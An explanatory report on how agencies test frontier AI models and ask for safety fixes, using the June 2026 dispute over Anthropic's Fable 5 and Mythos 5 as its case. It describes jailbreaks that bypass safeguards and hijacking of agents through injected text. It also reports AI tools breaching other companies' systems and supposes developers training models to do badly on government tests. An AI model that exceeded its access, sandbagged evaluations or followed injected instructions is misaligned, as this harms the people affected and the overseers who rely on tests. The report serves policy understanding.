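# Government requests to fix safety vulnerabilities in frontier AI models, and how to judge a developer's response

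## What a safety vulnerability in an AI model is, and which agencies look for them

A safety vulnerability in an AI model is a weakness through which the model could do serious harm or help a person do it. For example, a chatbot might write working attack code for anyone who phrases the request the right way. Agencies in the United States and Britain now search for such weaknesses in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, often starting before a model's public release. Developers mostly give these agencies access voluntarily.

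On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, over a weakness it considered dangerous. The American company Anthropic had released the models three days before, and it cut off every user to comply. The controls lasted until 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed from the first day that the weakness warranted them.

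### Four kinds of finding

People use "vulnerability" for at least four different things, and a fix for one can leave the others untouched.

A dangerous capability is a skill in the model that would be harmful if misused. At its release Mythos 5 could, by Anthropic's account, find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. This skill is not a malfunction, and people who defend computer networks want the model because of it. Developers usually manage the risk by restricting access. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Safeguards interfere with measuring a capability, so developers sometimes give testers versions with reduced guardrails, as SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported.

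A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help, and testing may show that it can fail. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but Anthropic judged it fit for general release because its safeguards are much stronger. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed those safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Fixing this kind of failure means repairing the safeguard, which leaves the model's skills unchanged.

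An ordinary security flaw is in the product around the model, such as a login system that lets one customer into another's account. Engineers repair it as they would in any web service. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through other software, make repairs harder because an outsider may be able to hijack one. John Gallagher of the security firm Viakoo gave SecureWorld the example of an attacker who manipulates an agent running a physical network into disabling its security protocols. The attacker may need only text that the agent takes for an instruction. Fixing the login system would not stop this, but the developer can limit the damage by restricting the agent's permissions.

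A model can behave harmfully without an attacker. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. Filtering users' requests does little to prevent such behaviour, since the user may have asked for something harmless. The developer has to train the model differently or confine it more tightly.

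In practice the categories overlap. The June order covered both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although according to Anthropic the report behind it concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Companies also use categories to decide which reports to accept. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks (prompts that get past a safeguard) from any vulnerability disclosure programmes they run, but accept conventional flaws such as broken authentication. A person who finds a jailbreak in one of these companies' models may have nowhere to report it. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release.

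### How safeguards work in layers

Developers do not rely on any one safeguard. For Fable 5, Anthropic combines access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring.

Anthropic uses several layers of safeguards, each of which misses some misuse, in the hope that another layer will stop it. Engineers call this defence in depth. If someone asks for help with ransomware, for example, access controls first determine whether the account may use the model. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or outputs it judges dangerous, then checks the request. If the classifier blocks it, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the classifier misses it, the model's own training should still lead it to decline, and if the model answers anyway, the classifier may block the output. Anthropic also reviews past use for patterns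 of misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company required customers to accept 30-day retention of their data with Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks and respond to them.

Cybersecurity requests are hard to classify because many are dual use, meaning they could help either defenders or attackers. Anthropic sorts them into four bands. Fable 5's classifiers should block all prohibited requests, including those for ransomware and other malware. They should also block high-risk dual-use work, such as writing exploits or testing a client's defences by breaking in, even though security professionals do this every day. Low-risk dual-use work, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, often goes through, but the classifiers block a large fraction of it as a precaution. Requests in the fourth band,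 such as debugging and installing patches, should pass.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. The difference matters because a real attack usually takes several steps, and a person who can get help with only one of them still has to manage the rest. Some tricks matter little. For example, Anthropic sees no cybersecurity risk in someone getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model, and the company publishes those instructions anyway.

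Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically of low to moderate severity and said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal one for Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, however, regard narrow jailbreaks aimed at high-risk subjects as dangerous in their own right. They also report that universal jailbreaks are not rare, citing research by one of them that found tens to hundreds in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. That no universal jailbreak is known after the thousands of hours of testing Anthropic describes is decent evidence that one would be hard to find, but weaker evidence that none exists.

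### Why a jailbreak is not a software bug

The word "vulnerability" comes from software security, and it leads people to expect a patch. That is reasonable for an ordinary bug, because an engineer can find the faulty lines, change them, and check that a previously failing test now passes. Everyone who installs the update gets the fix.

A language model has no such line. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. It learns from examples to decline dangerous requests, and a classifier learns in the same way what to flag as dangerous. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can add it and many variants to the training examples and train again. This changes what the system blocks, but only testing can show what still gets through. An attacker can reword the request, split it up or set it in a different context, and one of the new versions may work. Results also vary from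 one attempt to the next. For this reason developers state a fix as a rate. Anthropic says its retrained classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, a figure that applies to that technique and not to others that nobody has tried.

People disagree about how much of an obstacle this is. Google has refused to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, partly because it says fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, because blocking a family of known jailbreaks may take days, while making a model resist jailbreaks that nobody has thought of yet is a research problem.

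Blocking more harmful requests to an AI model also blocks more harmless ones, whereas a patch for an ordinary software bug seldom makes the software worse for other users. In a hypothetical example, a model receives a million requests about computer security in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest lets 50 harmful requests through and blocks 19,980 harmless ones. If the developer makes the classifier stricter, so that it catches 99% and wrongly flags 8%, only 10 harmful requests get through, but 79,920 harmless ones are blocked. That is about 1,500 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one stopped. Because harmful requests are rare, even a low error rate on harmless ones affects many users. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff in June with a new classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging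 more often than the old one did.

Better classifiers would ease the trade-off but cannot remove it, because a hired security tester and a criminal may type the same sentence. Anthropic says that in high-risk dual-use work, the difference is who is asking and under what authorisation. If the text doesn't contain that information, a classifier cannot learn to recover it from more training on text. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such requests until it has better ways of restricting access to only the people it knows are legitimate.

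### What a demand to "fix" a model can mean

On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that it suspected "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". It added that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, and that somebody will probably find universal ones in time. The company had an obvious interest in saying so then, but it had published the same view when it launched Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have less reason to excuse developers, since their article is mostly a complaint about how developers treat people who report jailbreaks. They also hold that current safeguards are not robust and that universal jailbreaks affect even the most advanced models. The long record of failures supports Anthropic's suspicion but does not prove that perfect resistance is impossible.

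If "fix it" means that no jailbreak may ever work again, the developer can comply only by withdrawing the model. Anthropic argued that requiring companies across the industry to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That may well be true, but whether a particular bypass is tolerable is a separate question, and a developer who responds to a specific report by saying that no model is perfect has not addressed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it.

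A developer can act on a narrower demand. The agency would name the behaviour it wants blocked and set a residual rate, the share of attempts that may still succeed after the fix. It would also have to say who will test the fix and which rewordings of the prompt they will try. If the agency is worried about a capability, it may do better to ask for limits on who can use the model.

### The agencies

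The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US Commerce Department's AI testing body and the industry's main point of contact in the government. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. SecureWorld reported that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It also tests safeguards. Earlier tests with Anthropic found ways around the company's safety mechanisms, which Anthropic then patched.

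That page uses CAISI's new official name, CAISSI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains. The agency is small for the work it has. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, said that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, that it had no permanent leader, and that it no longer published its research.

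The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in the White House, coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in about April 2026 the Commerce Secretary invited ONCD's head, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage CAISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics of that arrangement fear that politics will influence CAISI's findings, while others expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

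The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-security agency, has a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme. One of its top officials wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026). The tests the White House finalised in August 2026 measure hacking capabilities, so they show more about what a model can do than how well its safeguards hold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, decides which goods, software and technology may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals, and companies must follow its rules. The department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The department therefore has both testers who need a developer's consent and officials who can cut off that developer's foreign users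 overnight.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps to protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power grids. It focuses mainly on the systems that an attacker would use a model to target. The executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up voluntary government review of the most capable models before release, also directs the department to prioritise cyber defence, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centres.

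Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a directorate of the government's science and technology department. It studies what advanced models can do, and develops and tests measures against the risks. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release but has no legal power to make a company share a model. Its access depends on the goodwill of developers and of the US government. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, but dropped the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

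## Agreeing on tests and fixes before a release

Developers mostly submit to these tests by choice, so what an agency can expect from them depends largely on what the two sides have agreed. Agreeing is much easier before launch. If a tester finds something dangerous after launch, the agency is worried about attacks, the developer is worried about its customers, and they have to argue about the rules and the finding at the same time. The two sides need to settle seven things.

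1. Which models the agreement covers. The line might be a score on a test, an amount of computing power, or the developer's own judgement that a model is a large advance. Developers also update models after release, so the two sides need a rule for when a retrained version counts as a new model.
2. How much notice the agency gets. Testers want time, but a model that arrives early may be unfinished. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Testers who received the model at the start of that month would have attacked defences that were still changing. They could have measured its hacking skills sooner.
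3. What the testers get. A version without safeguards shows what a thief could do with the model, or a user with a good enough jailbreak. The finished version shows what the public can get out of it. Testers find gaps faster if the developer also explains how its classifiers work, but everyone who knows this could leak it.
4. Which dangers they test for. Cyberattacks and biological weapons need different experts, and a clean result on one tells an agency little about the other.
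5. What result would delay the release. A developer cannot plan around "serious concerns". It can plan around a rule that one jailbreak working for several kinds of attack means a delay.
6. Who decides. The people who find a problem may have no authority to ask for a delay, and two agencies may disagree about whether to ask.
7. What silence means. If the agency has not answered by the launch date, the developer needs to know whether it may go ahead, and whether the agency can still object afterwards. The government had reportedly raised no objection to Fable 5's launch, yet it imposed export controls three days later.

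### The June 2 order

By early May 2026 the White House was weighing an executive order on early government access to new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). An earlier Mythos model had caused alarm by finding security flaws very quickly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since matched it. President Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, saying the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. He signed a version of it twelve days later.

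*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, lists two notable changes between the May draft and the signed order. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult. The Next Web describes a draft that differed more from the signed order, with a formal mandate for CAISI and reporting requirements for companies. Whichever account of the draft is right, the signed order does not mention CAISI.

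Section 3 of the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers model review but doesn't publicly define a "covered frontier model". It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model counts as covered. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser and other officials, including the Commerce Secretary through NIST. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review.

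One sentence in the section leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, but it is unclear which determination this means. The sentence follows a clause about the benchmark, the threshold and the sharing of assessments with developers "as appropriate". The natural reading is that the director decides which models count as covered. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) takes it to mean that the director decides when to share the assessments. Under that reading, the NSA could withhold a company's results from the company.

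Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

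The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners, which may be well before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government's access could begin on 1 September, and the order sets no terms for October. When a developer releases to partners and the public on the same day, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the review period ends at the public launch.

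R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A 30-day review would take more than half of that gap, and the 90 days in the May draft would have been almost twice as long as the gap. But a review need not make releases less frequent, because a developer can train its next model while the government tests the current one. Each model would come out up to 30 days later, but still about 49 days after the previous one.

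The agencies may have more trouble keeping up than the developers. If the five companies with CAISI agreements each released a covered model every 49 days, and each model went through a full 30-day review, testers would face about 37 reviews a year, usually three at a time. By May 2026, CAISI had completed about 40 assessments since it began, only slightly more than that one-year total.

The order does not require the government to tell the developer about weaknesses a review finds, the developer to fix them, or anyone to test the fixes. It also does not specify which results should delay a release or which official could ask for a delay. The developer can apparently release the model when the period ends, even if it has heard nothing.

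The order mentions remediation only for flaws in ordinary software, in section 2(d). Under that section, the Treasury leads an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. Its staff coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and help prioritise and distribute patches. For example, if a new model found a flaw in the software that runs hospital pumps, the clearinghouse could help get a patch to the hospitals. But the clearinghouse would have no stated role in repairing the model if a government tester found a jailbreak that made the model write an attack on those pumps.

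Section 3(c) of Trump's order rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This protection is limited because section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. Section 5 also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer whose review ran to 45 days could not sue under the order.

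Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes how much institutional machinery it builds. That seems right, because a later president or Congress that wanted compulsory review would already have the benchmark, the review period and the responsible agencies.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI had its own agreements with developers well before the order. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made agreements with it on 5 May 2026. CAISI evaluates biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, so its work covers more of the fourth item on the list than the 2 June order does.

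A voluntary agreement gives CAISI access but no veto. CAISI can tell a developer what it found, and the developer can act on those findings, as Anthropic did after government tests in 2025. If the developer disagrees about how serious a finding is, CAISI has little to bargain with except its reputation, which it can build only by publishing its work.

CAISI has stopped publishing reports on its tests, according to the Associated Press, and The Next Web reported that its staff had to take a page down without learning why. A developer can still use an unpublished report to repair its model, but everyone else depends on the developer's account of the tests. For example, Anthropic itself announced at the end of June that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well think so, but without a report from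 CAISI, customers cannot see how long they tested, what they tried or what they got through.

When two governments want to test a model, someone also has to decide which one tests first. Under the 2024 agreements, the American institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the two companies. The Trump administration later asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until release, which in effect put US agencies first. That request has since been dropped.

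Having one government test first has some merit, because fewer people handle the unreleased model and the developer gets one set of requests at a time. But a tester who can start only after launch is looking for weaknesses at the same time as attackers. If both governments test during the same 30 days, the British tests need not add any delay.

### Anthropic's four commitments

On June 30, the day the government lifted the export controls, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government. Anthropic says it had already worked closely with officials for ten weeks while they developed the approach in the June 2 order.

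Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. The partners would receive both the models and their safeguards to test before broad release, and Anthropic staff would work alongside them. Anthropic's second commitment was to investigate quickly when somebody finds a significant jailbreak or a pattern of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it built in response so that others could test them independently. It would also send the government its threat intelligence reports before publishing them, and take part in the clearinghouse.

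The other two commitments were broader. Anthropic would set up teams for joint research with the government and provide significant computing power for the research. It would also work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The promise to let others test its fixes is the most useful of these commitments, because the June 2 order has no equivalent. The others are vague on points where disputes are likely to start. Anthropic gave no number of days for early access or for notifying the government of a jailbreak. It did not say who judges whether a model "materially" advances the frontier. If Anthropic does, it could keep a model out of early testing by judging the advance too small to count. It named no test result that would make it postpone a launch, and it did not promise to wait for the government's answer. Anthropic also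 had strong reasons to sound cooperative, because Fable 5 had been off the market for more than two weeks.

Anthropic itself asked for firmer rules, "codified in strong regulation" and applied equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI was also pressing the administration to codify a review process, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), and neither company liked the case-by-case decisions of that month. A developer can schedule its work around a 30-day review, but not around one with no fixed end, during which a rival may release a better model. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, described the industry as a "very rapid treadmill" on which labs constantly overtake one another.

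### Unpublished measures and reported rejections

Much of the process that followed was not public. On 5 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. Lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", and large technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. The contracts may help explain why a company would accept a voluntary process whose terms it could not discuss in public.

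The White House finalised its voluntary tests that month. DiMolfetta reported at the end of August that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The public therefore had no official list of the developers in the programme.

VandeHei (2026) described a much heavier form of review in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article published on 6 December. VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. The article likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models".

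If this is accurate, the voluntary programme works in practice more like a licensing system than section 3(c) suggests. The evidence is thin, however, because VandeHei names no rejected model and does not explain what a rejection involved. Officials may have advised a company to wait or threatened to use some other power. The "several models" could also include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose withdrawal was public. But VandeHei calls the government's handling of the related encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking", and a writer who approves of the government's approach has less reason to exaggerate how intrusive it is.

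Two days later, the NSA said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was helping AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, describes the statement as an apparent response to reports about restrictions on code-breaking research. The passages it quotes contradict the general claim that the NSA slows AI down, but they do not address whether the administration turned down particular models.

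The dispute over code-breaking matters for releases because it added a danger to the list at short notice. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The NSA then considered several rules, including one that would limit commercial AI users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), another Reuters story. OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they were already restricting this ability.

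A developer that prepared for August's hacking tests might therefore have needed another safeguard by December. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them. The parties to an agreement cannot predict every new danger, but they can agree in advance on how to add one to the agreement and whether it then applies to a model already under review.

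### How much of the test to publish

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A list of jailbreaks that worked would give attackers instructions, and the detailed results would show them which attacks a model could help with. Secrecy also keeps the test valid. A high score on this test brings a government review, so a developer that knew the questions would have a reason to train its model to do badly on them. It could also train the model to refuse those particular requests without guarding against similar ones.

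These reasons apply less well to the threshold. A developer can ask whether a model in development counts as covered, so it could get a fair idea of where the line lies from a few answers. An attacker gains little from knowing the passing score on a test he cannot see. Publishing the threshold might tempt a developer to stop just short of it, but the agencies could reserve the right to review models slightly below the line.

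Developers bear much of the burden of secrecy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI innovation and security executive order* (2026) warns that classification may limit transparency and give the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice. A company that does not know which test results would delay its model cannot work on the problems in advance, and learns of them in the last 30 days before launch, when changing the model is most likely to disrupt the release.

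Outsiders can no longer check whether the agencies are competent or treat companies alike. Equal treatment is a particular concern because around March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which according to Axios effectively blacklisted the company. If the government secretly rejected an Anthropic model after that, nobody outside could tell whether the reason was the test results or the company's dispute with the Pentagon. If a well-connected company got a dangerous model approved, the favouritism would be just as hard to detect, because independent researchers would have no published standard to compare the model with.

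The government would resolve most of this conflict by publishing the rules of its tests and keeping the questions secret. Learner drivers likewise know that running a red light means failing the test, but they don't know which route the examiner will choose. The agencies could publish the dangers they test for, the kind of result that would delay a release and the title of the official who decides, while keeping the tasks, prompts and detailed results classified.

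Governments should also disclose that they asked for a delay, though perhaps not at once. If a government announced that it was holding back a model because of its hacking abilities, foreign spies would know which company to steal from. Waiting until the developer has fixed the problem or abandoned the model would reduce that risk, and researchers could still count the delays and compare how companies fared.

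### A model agreement

The following hypothetical agreement is between a developer and CAISI, with the NSA as a second tester. It fills in the seven items in the order given at the start. The two sides could reasonably choose different numbers.

1. The agreement covers any model that the developer expects to exceed its best released model by an agreed margin on public tests of hacking or biology. It also covers any other unreleased model that CAISI requests by name. A retrained version counts as new if it exceeds the same margin, or if the developer has weakened its safeguards.
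2. The developer provides the model 30 days before anyone outside the company and the government receives it, including trusted partners. It provides the nearly finished safeguards at least 14 days before. If it makes a major change to them after that, the testers get five days with the new version, even if this moves the launch.
3. Named testers receive a version without safeguards on secure computers, the finished version through the interface that customers will use, and a written explanation of the classifiers. UK AISI receives the same access at the same time.
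4. The testers examine help with cyberattacks, including code-breaking, and with biological and chemical weapons. CAISI may add a danger by giving written reasons. The addition applies from the next model onwards, unless both sides agree that it is urgent.
5. The release waits if testers find a universal jailbreak, or a narrow one that gives an attacker substantial help beyond what existing tools provide. CAISI describes the behaviour it wants blocked and gives the developer the evidence. The developer then repairs the safeguard, and CAISI makes 1,000 new attempts, including rewordings that the developer has not seen. The release can go ahead if no more than ten succeed and none of the ten gives substantial help. For lesser weaknesses, the two sides agree on a date for a fix after launch.
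6. CAISI's director alone may request a delay, in writing, after consulting the NSA. The developer's chief executive decides whether to accept and replies in writing within two days. If the developer launches anyway, CAISI may publish the fact that it asked for a delay, with a general reason.
7. If CAISI has made no written request by the end of the 30 days, and the testers have had the time with the safeguards that item 2 requires, the developer may launch. Silence does not mean approval, and CAISI may still report a weakness that it finds later. In that case it shares its evidence and gives the developer 72 hours to respond before asking for the model's withdrawal, unless somebody is already using the weakness to cause serious harm.

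## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic and the US government had publicly settled few of these points when Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Three days later, they had to argue about several of them in one afternoon. The main dates are well established because Anthropic published two statements, reporters saw the Commerce Department's letters, and an official later testified to Congress. The phone calls are much harder to reconstruct because nearly everything the press reported about them came from anonymous officials or anonymous people close to Anthropic, and each group was blaming the other at the time.

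### Before the launch

Relations between Anthropic and the government had been poor since 3 March, when the Pentagon named the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In April the company released its first Mythos model to a small group of companies, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, began meeting senior White House officials. Both sides called the meetings productive, according to the Politico article *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026).

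A dispute then began over who could use Mythos. According to a Washington Post report summarised in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

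If so, Amazon's later warning triggered a decision that some officials already wanted. The Post's sources were anonymous, however. Gizmodo also points to the Post's disclosure that its owner is Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, and the story suits Amazon because it makes the company's warning look less decisive.

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff tested Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reports thousands of hours of testing in total but does not break the figure down by group, so government testers may have done much of the work or very little.

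Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned launch date and that the government did not object. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's later, stronger claim that the government had explicitly approved the release. Neither article cites a document that would show whether the government approved the release or only did not object.

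Officials complained in the same article that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 order. The company does not seem to have formally breached it. The order was voluntary and a week old when the model launched, and the agencies had until 1 August to decide which models it covered.

### Amazon's warning

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after its release and found a way around its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, but give no date. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House.

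Accounts differ on how that came about. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised the finding on a call scheduled about something else, then followed officials' advice to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. Amazon says only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

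Amazon had several interests in the dispute. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its cloud business, AWS, sells access to Anthropic's models. It also builds AI models that compete with them. As one of the first partners in Project Glasswing, it also had access to Mythos. Amazon loses money as an investor and cloud host when a popular Anthropic model goes offline, but it may gain customers for its own models. As a cloud host, it also has reason to worry about hackers getting better tools. Nothing public shows which of these interests mattered most to Jassy, or whether he expected export controls to follow.

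Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Cai and Haslett heard something similar, but neither they nor Axios name the companies or explain what the companies had found. Anthropic understood on 12 June that the government knew of one potential jailbreak. The other callers may have been repeating Amazon's finding, or may have had evidence that Anthropic had not seen.

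### Friday 12 June, hour by hour

All times are Eastern.

- Morning: Bessent, the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model, officials told Cai and Haslett. Another official told Axios that the administration spent hours "early Friday" trying to get Anthropic to withdraw it.
- About noon: officials first asked for Amodei, according to a person close to Anthropic, who says the company offered other senior leaders until he was free. Officials say they heard that he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic calls this "absolutely false".
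- About 1 pm: the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", an Anthropic source told Axios.
- Afternoon: Amodei took part in three calls with a group that included Bessent, Cairncross and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was narrow, and asked for more time and information. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", a senior White House official told Cai and Haslett.
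- 5:21 pm: Anthropic received Lutnick's letter.
- About 10 pm: users lost access to Fable 5.

Bloomberg (2026), which saw a copy of the letter, reported that Anthropic would need a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

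In principle, Anthropic could keep serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Officials had asked for a full shutdown that afternoon.

### From the shutdown to the return

On Saturday 13 June David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI and crypto czar, posted the administration's position on X. He hoped that Anthropic would fix the weakness, after which "the export control is lifted, and Fable goes back into general release". He called the problem serious but said that it "should be easily resolved" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Cai and Haslett's list of participants in the calls does not include Sacks, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described him that week as stepping back from daily work, so his account of what Amodei said is probably second-hand.

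Over the weekend Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, had several hours-long calls with Lutnick and Cairncross. The first in-person meetings were on Monday 15 June, according to Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026). Lutnick's department and Cairncross's office held the meetings, and Chris Fall, the head of CAISI, took part. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who evaluates and stress-tests its models, Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, and Nicholas Carlini, its lead security researcher. The three explained how the safeguards worked.

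By Tuesday the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press accounts said officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are. Anthropic could meet this demand, and the change may have restarted the talks.

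Access to Mythos 5 was restored first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex listed the organisations that no longer needed a licence, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees.

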